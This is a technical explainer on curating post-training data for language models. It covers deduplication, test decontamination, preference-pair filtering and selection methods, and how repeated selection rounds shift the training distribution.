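Two prompts are redundant if a model trained on one would gain almost nothing from the other. This depends on their answers as well as their wording. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" look alike but need very different answers, so a model trained on only one may answer the other badly. Curators can usually remove one of two similar prompts if their answers are also similar. When identical prompts have contradictory answers, one answer may be wrong, and removing a copy at random could leave the wrong one.

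Deciding whether to remove maths problems that differ only in their numbers is more difficult. A model that can already solve such problems learns little from another version, but several versions make it harder for a model that can't solve them to rely on memorising one answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues provide some evidence that training on rewritten problems improves performance on new problems more than training on exact copies does. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, using either exact copies or rewritten versions. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other half, while rewritten versions raised it by 8.7 and 7.2. The difference on the other half could be due to chance, but the difference was much larger on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, where the score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 with rewritten problems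 and fell to 49.2 with exact copies.

Rewriting doesn't always help. Accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell from 36.9% to about 28% after training on versions with shuffled clues, substituted categories and new wording. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes may have moved the puzzles and their solutions too far from the originals.

The right amount of deduplication may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, different texts with the same meaning produce the same gradients, so the model learns nothing new from the second text. The finding is about pre-training, but if it also holds in post-training, a similarity threshold that suits a small model would leave too many near-duplicates for a large one.

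All three matching methods miss some redundancy. The Olmo 3 team found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki, a video game character popular in role-play, in a 57,819-example draft of its chat data for RL. The conversations could differ in wording and plot, so the team limited each character to ten examples.

### Removing test questions

Decontamination uses the same matching methods to compare training data with benchmark questions, because any overlap can inflate test scores.

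The Olmo 3 team split each test item into 8-grams, or runs of eight tokens, and removed from all its post-training data any example that contained at least half of them. For example, the question "Find the least positive integer that is divisible by 17 and whose digits sum to 17" has 16 tokens if each word or number counts as one, which gives nine 8-grams. A training example would be removed if it contained at least five of them, as it would if it copied any 12 consecutive tokens from the question.

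The rule can produce false positives when a test item consists largely of stock phrases, such as instructions for formatting an answer, so the team inspected the matches for each benchmark and ignored text unrelated to the task. Unrelated math problems can also share notation such as "x + y = 1", so the team ignored 8-grams made up mostly of single-character tokens. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes another safeguard for pre-training data, which is to ignore any 13-gram that also appears in the benchmark's own training questions.

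False negatives are harder to fix. Replacing "divisible by" with "a multiple of" in the question above leaves seven unchanged words on either side, so no 8-gram matches and the overlap falls from 100% to zero, although the problem is the same. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, reports finding test questions in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its training data, but acknowledges that its 8-gram search can't find paraphrases or translations. The low figure therefore mostly shows that verbatim copies are rare.

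Reworded copies are far more common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the SFT, preference and RL data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning model, along with 1% of its pre-training data. They found an equivalent or more general version of every MBPP problem, and of 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a programming competition site. No standard decontamination method they tried removed more than 6.5% of these matches. The methods they tried included the tool the Olmo 3 team had used earlier in training but not the team's 8-gram rule, which has the same weakness.

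Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the RL data. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 during RL, and they attribute the rise mainly to the copied puzzles. An 8-gram check should catch exact copies easily, so it was probably applied incorrectly. The Olmo 3 team has since fixed the data.

To measure the effect of reworded questions, researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 clean SFT examples with rewritten murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean data, measured on mysteries that had no rewritten version in the training data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse in the later passes. Contamination doesn't always raise scores. When the Olmo 3 team compared two late pre-training runs,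 the model did better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after the team removed copies of the test.

Removing every reworded test question would also remove basic exercises that a coding dataset would normally contain. MBPP, for example, includes tasks such as computing the volume of a sphere or finding the even numbers in a list. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also testing the model on a second benchmark from the same field. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, the model has probably learned the style of that test more than the skill.

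## Filtering preference pairs

A preference pair can have faults that a single example can't. In the earlier problem, whose right answer is 476, the label is reversed if the chosen solution ends in 289 and the rejected one in 476. If both solutions reach 476 by the same steps, they are nearly equal and the label means little. If one ends in 289 and the other in 323, both are wrong. If both are right but only the chosen one has headings and bold type, the model mostly learns formatting from the pair.

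### Reversed labels

The usual filter for reversed labels scores both answers with a reward model and drops the pair if the rejected answer scores higher. Dropping these pairs is safer than swapping their labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and a reward model ranks the better answer higher 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the labellers' mistakes. Its ranking will contradict 26% of the labels. Dropping those pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to under 3%, though about two thirds of the dropped pairs had correct labels. Swapping the labels instead makes every label match the reward model's ranking, so 20% are wrong. In practice the gain from dropping is smaller, because reward models and people tend to make mistakes on the same close pairs.

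*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested swapping on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with answers from many models. The results were measured on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. With swapping, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for a Llama 3 model. Label smoothing, which treated each label as 60% likely to be correct, gave 15.2% and 17.7%. Neither method changed the win rates much, so either UltraFeedback has few reversed labels or these methods are poor at correcting them.

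### Nearly equal answers

Llama 3's annotators rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the rejected one. Meta trained its reward models and ran DPO only on pairs labelled "better" or "significantly better". Results from Llama 2 explain this choice. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choices on 80.7% of the clearest pairs but only 54.7% of the closest, where guessing would give 50%. The labels on close pairs may have been almost random, or the differences may have been too fine for the model to learn. Either way, the model learned little from close pairs, which become more common as models improve from round to round.

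Developers can also keep the close pairs and ask more of the clear ones. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m inside the reward model's loss,

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

and made m larger for clearer pairs. With m = 1, a lead of 2 points gives a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta removed the term for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

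Most open datasets don't record how strong each preference was, so curators use the gap between the reward model scores of the two responses. Djuhera and colleagues found that these gaps cluster around zero in HelpSteer, one of the five open datasets they studied. DPO on HelpSteer raised a Llama 3.1 model's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 50.4, while DPO on TuluDPO, the preference data from Ai2's Tülu 3, raised it to 54.0. But HelpSteer is also smaller and more of its prompts are badly written, so its close pairs may not be the main reason for the smaller gain.

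### Whether annotators need to agree

Another way to remove doubtful pairs is to have several annotators judge each pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Nie and colleagues tested this with conversations from Meta's AI characters. Three annotators each judged which of two answers was more engaging. The team then trained reward models on three versions of the data and measured their accuracy on two test sets.

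| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous test pairs | Accuracy on test pairs with one random label |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| Every pair, one label at random | 71.0% | 60.2% |
| Every pair, all three labels | 70.6% | 58.9% |

Requiring unanimous labels made almost no difference to training, even compared with including contradictory labels for the same pair. A second kind of reward model, which reads both answers together, also showed little difference, scoring 72.9% with unanimous labels and 72.5% with random ones.

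Agreement mattered much more for evaluation. The training seems to have achieved almost nothing when judged by single random labels. Wrong labels in a test set shrink the measured differences between models. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a true gain of 4 points is measured as 4(1 − 2e) points, or 1.2 points when e is 35%.

Training tolerates random label errors because they mostly cancel out. Suppose people prefer one kind of answer 90% of the time, and a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random. The data will show a preference of 74%. A reward model fitted to it will learn a score gap of 1.0 instead of 2.2, but will still rank the answers in the right order. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If all three annotators overrate long answers, they will agree, so the filter will keep their mistakes.

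Nie and colleagues note that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Their experiment used the same pool of pairs throughout, so they didn't compare collecting three labels per pair with spending the same money on labelling three times as many pairs once. Labelling more pairs once seems the better use of a training budget, as long as each pair in the test set gets several labels.

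### Bad answers and differences of style

A correctly labeled pair can still contain nothing worth imitating if both answers are bad. A curator can set a minimum reward score for the chosen answer, but these scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the threshold will also remove some prompts on which every answer scores low. Another option is to repair the pair. Nie and colleagues had annotators write a better answer when both answers broke a character's instructions.

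The same team removed pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't use these features as a shortcut. A filter that checks each pair separately misses small differences that usually run in the same direction. If the chosen answer is ten words longer in nine pairs out of ten, no single pair stands out, but a reward model can still learn to prefer length. Nie and colleagues therefore also compared how often features such as the phrase "I feel like" appeared in the chosen and rejected answers across the whole dataset.

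Some differences of style are legitimate reasons to prefer one answer over another. In Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of programming answers, Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in which both programs do the same thing and the chosen answer only adds commentary. Whether to drop these pairs depends on whether the developer wants more commentary.

### Combining the filters

Djuhera and colleagues combined several of these filters to build UltraMix from their five datasets. They kept a pair only if it met all of these conditions:

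1. A model judge rated the prompt good or excellent, and harder than "very easy".
2. The reward model gave the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.
3. The chosen answer scored above the bottom quarter of its dataset. For the code dataset, it had to be in the top fifth.

After deduplication, 170,000 pairs remained, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, which had been the best of the five. The Llama 3.1 model trained on this mix averaged 54.2, barely above TuluDPO's 54.0, but did worse at coding and following instructions.

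The team suspected that the filters had removed too many useful prompts, so it added 17,000 maths and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring answers but only average prompts. The average rose to 56.0, and the final mix of 190,000 pairs beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. It is less clear why the mix did better. The published task shares show the last 3,000 pairs raising information seeking from 33% to 39% of the mix, which is impossible because those pairs make up less than 2% of it. UltraMix also draws on four datasets besides TuluDPO, so some of its advantage may come from the extra sources rather than the filters.

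*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes curation on a far larger scale. Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them in two stages. People supervised the first stage, and model judges guided by their work extended the curation to the rest. The developers then trained eight reward models on the data. On average over seven benchmarks, the model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier model with 70 billion. The model with 8 billion ranked first among open models on all seven. Better data probably helped the smaller model win, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of having so many pairs.

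### The dispute over close pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue that close pairs, which Meta's approach treats as poor data, are the most valuable. They score each pair by its implicit reward gap, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. They calculate this gap using a public Llama 3 model that has been through preference training, together with its SFT version, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

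Their argument relies on DPO giving a pair less weight as its gap grows, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds little to training. But the gap comes from a different model from the one being trained. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to its reference model, so for that policy every pair has a gap of zero and the same weight.

On four datasets, DPO on the selected tenth gave length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than DPO on a random tenth. Each difference is small for a test of 805 prompts, though the selected tenth did better in all four cases. Reward models trained on the selected tenth also beat those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but those trained on the full dataset did better on three. For one dataset, accuracy on reasoning comparisons was 61.4% after training on the selected tenth and 83.5% after training on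 the full data.

Gao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They split a dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO, and measure each model's loss on the other half. After doing this three times, they average the losses for each pair and drop the pairs with the highest averages, which they call difficult. Removing the most difficult half of UltraFeedback raised the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and the Llama 3 model's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The method also presents the remaining pairs from easiest to hardest, but shuffling them made little difference in a separate test, so most of the gain came from removing the difficult pairs.

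Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, go further and keep only the pairs with the largest gaps. To test the alternatives, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the ranking, using both implicit reward gaps and gaps from a separate reward model. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4 on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback.

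| Pairs used | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Implicit gap, largest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit gap, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit gap, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Reward model gap, largest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward model gap, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward model gap, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
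| Largest on both measures combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with gaps near zero gave somewhat worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons. Training on pairs with the most negative gaps, where the scoring model rates the rejected response well above the chosen one, gave far worse results in all six. Deng and colleagues also found that models learn these pairs as fast as the ones with large positive gaps, so a rapidly falling loss is not evidence that the labels are right.

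Large gaps aren't always safe either. On TL;DR, the pairs with the largest implicit gaps gave a much lower win rate than random ones. Deng and colleagues found that implicit gaps and reward model gaps correlate only weakly, so they combined the two. They convert each gap to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, and then calculate

P = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.93, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.5, so a pair needs support from both measures to rank highly. In later tests on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, training on the top 10% of pairs by this measure gave length-controlled win rates 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than training on the full dataset.

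### Whether both sides mean the same thing by "difficult"

The two sides use almost the same score. Gao and colleagues' loss is −log σ(gap), which always falls as the gap rises, so ranking pairs by loss is the same as ranking them by implicit gap in reverse. Here is how the three methods would treat three pairs, if they all agreed on the gaps:

| Implicit gap | Loss | Qi and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
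|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | keep last | keep first | keep first |
| +0.1 | 0.64 | keep second | drop second | low priority |
| −3 | 3.05 | keep first | drop first | exclude |

Qi and colleagues rank preference pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute value. Their argument about gradients assumes that gaps aren't negative, but their selection rule doesn't exclude negative ones. If the scoring model rates the rejected response higher in a quarter of pairs, as reward models do on several open datasets, the lowest tenth contains only such pairs and leaves out the pairs with gaps closest to zero. Qi and colleagues don't report how many of their gaps were negative.

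One of their own results suggests that the bottom of the ranking does contain bad pairs. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, reward model accuracy was 70.6% when training on the lowest-ranked tenth and 70.1% when training on all the data, but only 62.8% when training on the lowest twentieth. Too little data probably doesn't explain the drop, because a twentieth of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 pairs from another dataset were enough for 75.9%.

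The results on UltraFeedback still conflict. Deng and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps ruined the model, while Qi and colleagues selected pairs from the same end of the ranking and did slightly better than random selection. The difference may come from the scoring models. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a negative gap meant that a pair contradicted the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a model aligned on other data, so a negative gap could mean that the dataset contained a preference the model had never learned. Neither group tested this explanation.

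Qi and colleagues include Gao and colleagues' method as a baseline and report that it did worse than their own. But they describe it as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward model uncertainty, which isn't the procedure above. They also limit it to 10% of the data, though it was designed to keep about half, and Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping only the easiest pairs gives poor results.

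*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for tokens that are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and keeps the 5% of pairs for which the untrained model's output fits this pattern least. Its main results combine this selection with an extra term in the training loss, so they give little evidence of the filter's effect on its own.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs do harm mostly because they are beyond the model's ability, not because they are mislabelled, since reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% didn't help. That result makes it unlikely that most of the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but a large minority could be. If half of the labels were wrong, for example, reversing all of them would correct one half and spoil the other, and the number of errors would stay the same.

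The experiment with model size is better evidence. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, although both used the same labels. A larger model can apparently learn from pairs that confuse a smaller one, though it might just cope better with wrong labels.

Developers have strong reason to remove pairs when two independent measures contradict the label. They have less reason to remove close pairs, which seem to be less useful than average rather than harmful. Removing close pairs makes most sense when training compute is limited or more clear pairs are available.

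### The quality of the chosen answer

Ranking pairs by their gap ignores how good the chosen answer is. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied the two separately. For each prompt they took five answers, ranked them from best to worst with a reward model, and ran DPO on different pairings, starting from Tülu 3's SFT model. These are the length-controlled win rates with prompts from UltraFeedback, where the starting model scored 12.7%:

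| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Pairing even the two worst answers doubled the win rate. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the same pairing still raised the win rate but lowered the instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5.

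Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected answer, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets that varied either the quality of the chosen answers or the gap, while holding the other nearly constant. When the gaps were similar, better chosen answers raised the win rate by 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. When the chosen answers were identical, wider gaps raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 points, even though the gap more than tripled in the second comparison. By this measure, developers gain far more from improving the chosen answers than from finding worse answers to reject.

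However, the smallest average gap in those datasets was 1.3 points, so they contain few near-ties. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, covered the smaller gaps. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model itself, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

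When the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean, a Llama 3 model's win rate was 48.2% if the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the mean, but only 34.6% if it was one standard deviation above. Widening a small gap between the two answers therefore helps a great deal. Together with Pan and colleagues' results, this suggests that widening it further soon stops helping.

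Too wide a gap between the two answers can do harm. Developers often pair the best answer with the worst, but this gave a win rate about 3 points lower than the most effective pairing. For most of the models, the win rate also stayed flat or fell as the number of sampled answers rose from 5 to 200. The worst of 200 answers is likely to have an obvious flaw, so the model can learn to reject it without learning much about quality. Consistent with this, best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues compared, but did not produce the best model.

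They recommend choosing the best of all the sampled answers and rejecting the worst of just five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, however, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position of the rejected answer probably isn't critical.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

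For Olmo 3, Ai2 built its preference pairs by delta learning, which always takes the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected answer from a much weaker one. Nobody has to compare the answers, because the strong model's will usually be better. The weaker model should rarely give the better answer to a hard prompt, but both may answer easy prompts equally well, so removing pairs with a small quality gap could still be useful there.

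The success of this method seems to conflict with the finding that the chosen answer matters most. SFT on the strong model's answers made Olmo worse, so the gain from DPO can't have come from imitating them. Pan and colleagues' own mathematics offers an explanation. If chosen answers come from a distribution π_w and rejected answers independently from π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

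π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Suppose Olmo checks its arithmetic in 50% of its answers, the strong model in 40% and the weak one in 10%. SFT on the strong model's answers would pull Olmo down towards 40%. With β = 1, the formula gives 86%, because checking is four times as common in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. A smaller β gives an even higher percentage, although real training stops well before reaching the value the formula gives.

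Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, but their formula implies this only in special cases. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the best policy is exactly the distribution of the chosen answers. They also prove that DPO is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers when the rejected answers come from the current policy and β is small. When they tested this, the win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for SFT. Neither case applies to Olmo 3, whose rejected answers came from a much weaker model.

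The quality of the chosen answer probably matters most when that answer is much better than what the policy can already write. Once the policy is about as good as the available teachers, it can still improve by training on the contrast between a strong and a weak model's answers. That contrast includes every behavior more common in the strong model, even unwanted ones such as sycophancy.

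## How selection changes the training distribution, once and over repeated rounds

Filtering examples by a rule rather than at random changes the mixture the model learns from. When developers train in rounds, they apply such filters to a model already shaped by earlier filtering, so a slight bias in the filter can become a strong one in the model.

### How far a filter moves the data

Suppose a rule keeps a share a of the pool. An example that survives had probability p(x) before and has p(x)/a afterwards, because the survivors' probabilities have to add up to one again. The log of the ratio is −ln a for every survivor, so the average is the same:

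KL( filtered ‖ raw ) = −ln a

A filter that keeps a share a of the data shifts the training distribution by at most −ln a nats, measured as KL divergence from the original. The shift equals this maximum unless the filter drops some examples at random, which makes it smaller. Without random dropping, keeping half of the data shifts the distribution by 0.69 nats, and keeping a quarter shifts it by 1.39. The shifts from successive filters add up, so halving the data twice also gives 1.39 nats. Meta removed 95% of Behemoth's SFT data, which shifted the distribution by up to 3 nats.

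Rejection sampling needs a different formula, because it keeps the best of n answers to each prompt instead of a fixed share of a pool. Give every answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score no higher. Ranks of random answers are spread evenly over that range. The best of n has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), since any of the n answers could be the best one and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. Averaging the log of that density gives

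KL( best of n ‖ model ) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this value, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It also proved that the best of n answers beats a single random answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as measured by the reward used to pick the best answer.

| Answers per prompt | Bound on KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
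|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 97% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |

Their counterexample to the exact formula is a model with only two possible answers, equally likely, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which moves the model ln 2 = 0.69 nats, however many answers are drawn. For a hundred draws, the formula gives 3.62 nats. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to repeat an answer among the n drawn, as with long answers, but too high for short answers such as yes or no.

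The same limit applies when a verifier marks answers only as right or wrong. Keeping a correct answer can move the distribution of answers by at most −ln p, where p is the pass rate. The limit is 0.11 nats for a prompt the model solves 90% of the time and 2.08 nats for one it solves 12.5% of the time, so selecting correct answers can change the distribution far more for hard prompts than for easy ones.

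For Llama 3, Meta drew between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, so the bound is between 1.40 and 2.43 nats. The lower figure is almost the same as the shift from keeping the top quarter of a pool. Rejection sampling keeps one answer to every prompt, so the mixture of prompts doesn't change, whereas a cut across the whole pool can remove a kind of prompt entirely. Nie and colleagues combined the two methods for Meta's AI characters, keeping the best answer to a prompt only if its reward passed a fixed threshold. This rule removes prompts from the data when all their answers score low.

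KL divergence in this direction also understates how much selection removes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for the opposite direction, from the original model to the selected answers, which is 6.7 nats for ten answers and 25.6 for thirty. These values are large because selection makes ordinary answers very unlikely. With thirty draws, a middle-ranked answer is about 18 million times less likely to appear in the selected data than in the model's unfiltered output.

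### What a filter removes by accident

The number of nats doesn't show which examples the filter removed. For example, a pool of 100,000 examples might include 20,000 difficult coding tasks. If each coding task has a 5% chance of passing the filter and every other example has a 30% chance, about 1,000 coding tasks and 24,000 other examples will remain. The filter keeps a quarter of the data, and the share of coding tasks falls from 20% to 4%.

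The total shift is 1.39 nats, but only 0.11 of that comes from the change in the balance between coding and everything else. The other 1.28 comes from choosing among examples of the same kind, as the developer intended. A developer who monitored only the total could easily miss a four-fifths drop in the coding share.

A general formula covers this case and many others. For any feature f of an example, such as its length or whether it involves code,

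average of f after filtering − average before = Cov(pass, f) / a

where "pass" is 1 for examples that survive and 0 for the rest, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. In the coding example the covariance is −0.04, and dividing by 0.25 gives the drop of 16 points. The filter never has to measure a feature to change it. It only has to favour something that goes along with it.

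Meta's strict check on Llama 3's coding answers removed too many hard prompts. Rejection sampling had produced answers that mixed prose with code, and some contained only pseudocode or a small edit to a larger program, so Meta often couldn't run them. Instead, it had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and kept only answers with both points. Benchmark scores fell, and Meta then had answers to some of the hardest prompts rewritten. It didn't publish how far scores fell or how much they recovered.

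Giving the surviving examples extra weight would have been a weaker remedy than rewriting. To bring coding back to 20% in the example above, each of the 1,000 surviving coding examples would need six times the weight of a non-coding example. This would restore the share, but 19,000 prompts would still be missing. The survivors are probably the easiest of the original tasks, so repeating them would teach the model nothing about the hard ones.

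### Quotas by topic, length and difficulty

A developer can prevent the imbalance by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Keeping the best quarter of the coding examples and the best quarter of the rest leaves coding at 20% of the data. But only 1,000 of those 5,000 coding examples would have passed the original filter, so a quota works best if the developer also repairs the answers in the other 4,000.

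After removing prompts that were close in meaning, Nie and colleagues set several quotas. At least 10% of the examples had to be the first turn of a conversation, because a character's opening reply shapes the user's impression of it, and no character could account for more than 3% of the conversations. They then sampled within groups defined by language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length, prompt quality and difficulty, so that the final shares matched either real traffic or a preset target. They report no separate test of the quotas.

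A quota can protect only the features that someone thought to list, and it depends on measuring them correctly. A quota for difficult prompts does harm if the difficulty score measures something else, as when selecting prompts by low average reward produced four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

Quotas matter most for small groups of examples. When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on short examples alone, the model became much worse at handling long documents. Adding synthetic long examples amounting to 0.1% of the data gave the best balance between short and long tasks. A general quality filter could remove nearly all of a group that small without visibly changing the dataset's size or average score. But Meta used only short examples in the DPO stage and saw no harm to long-document performance, possibly because DPO took fewer training steps.

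Sun and colleagues measured the effects of selection without such protection. They selected 10% of Vision-Flan using different combinations of the three terms in their formula (effect on the model, quality and variety), then compared training on each subset with training on the full set.

| Basis for selection | Share of full-data performance |
|---|---|
| Effect on the model | 92.3% |
| Effect and quality | 93.3% |
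| Random | 95.3% |
| Effect and variety | 99.3% |
| Quality and variety | 100.2% |
| All three | 102.6% |

Selecting by the scores without the variety term gave worse results than random selection. Sun and colleagues think the examples with the strongest effect were concentrated in a narrow, easy region of the data. Random selection scored between 93.0% and 95.3% across subset sizes, and more data didn't always help, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Adding the variety term improved results by several times that much.

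### Repeating the selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model trains for many rounds on selected samples of its own output. They had image generators in mind. Users of these often choose one picture out of four, and the chosen pictures end up in later training sets. The mathematics applies to text as well. Each round works like this:

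1. The current model p_t produces K candidates.
2. A user picks one of them. The chance of picking x is proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is a fixed reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The next model learns the distribution of the picks.

When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of x by exp(r(x)) and rescales. After t rounds,

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp( t · r(x) )

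Suppose a model gives two types of answer equally often, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The odds in favour of the better type grow by a factor of 2.72 each round, so its share rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. A type that starts at only 1% reaches 60% after five rounds. A smaller difference in reward has the same effect but takes more rounds. If the rewards differ by just 0.1, perhaps because users like slightly longer answers, the favoured type reaches 73% after ten rounds and 95% after thirty.

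The formula has the same form as the optimal policy under RL with a KL penalty. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of selection are equivalent to one RL run with a penalty coefficient of β = 1/t. Each extra round therefore weakens the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, even though no setting has changed.

They also prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. As the average rises, the variance shrinks towards zero. In the end the model gives only the highest-rewarded answers that it could already give at the start, in their original proportions. In theory, answers tied for the highest reward all survive, but reward models seldom give exact ties, and any lasting difference in reward eventually determines which answers remain.

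Rejection sampling with a reward model is stricter than a user's choice because it always takes the top-scored answer, even when its lead is small. In the example with two types of answer, picking the best of ten would raise the better type from 50% to 99.9% in one round. If the model learns each selection perfectly and the reward never changes, t rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^t. Six rounds of best-of-ten are therefore as strict as choosing the best of a million answers, with a KL bound of 12.8 nats, although the developer has drawn only 60 answers per prompt.

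No real pipeline goes that far. These results assume that the model reproduces its training data exactly, samples are unlimited, the reward stays fixed and the training set contains only selected answers. In each of Llama 3's six rounds, Meta trained a new reward model, restarted from the pre-trained model and mixed in other data. Each of these steps limits the drift, but the reward model's errors can still build up across rounds.

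Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, closer to quality filtering, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A model judge that recognises good answers more easily in some subjects could have the same effect on a text dataset.

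### Keeping some of the original data

Adding original data in every round limits how much selection can reduce the share of any type of answer. If a fraction s of each training set comes from the original distribution, every type keeps at least s times its original share, however strong the selection against it. For example, if half of each training set is original data, every type keeps at least half its original share.

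The table applies the rule above to two types of answer that start out equal, with rewards of 1 and 0. The third row assumes that each round adds as many selected answers as the original dataset contained and that nothing is thrown away.

| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected answers only, many candidates | 73% | 88% | 95% | over 99.9% |
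| Selected answers only, two candidates | 62% | 72% | 82% | 99.7% |
| All earlier data plus newly selected answers | 62% | 68% | 72% | 84% |
| Half original data, half selected answers | 62% | 66% | 67% | 67% |

Keeping all the earlier data slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because the original examples make up a shrinking share of the total, only 9% by the tenth round. Holding that share fixed stops the drift.

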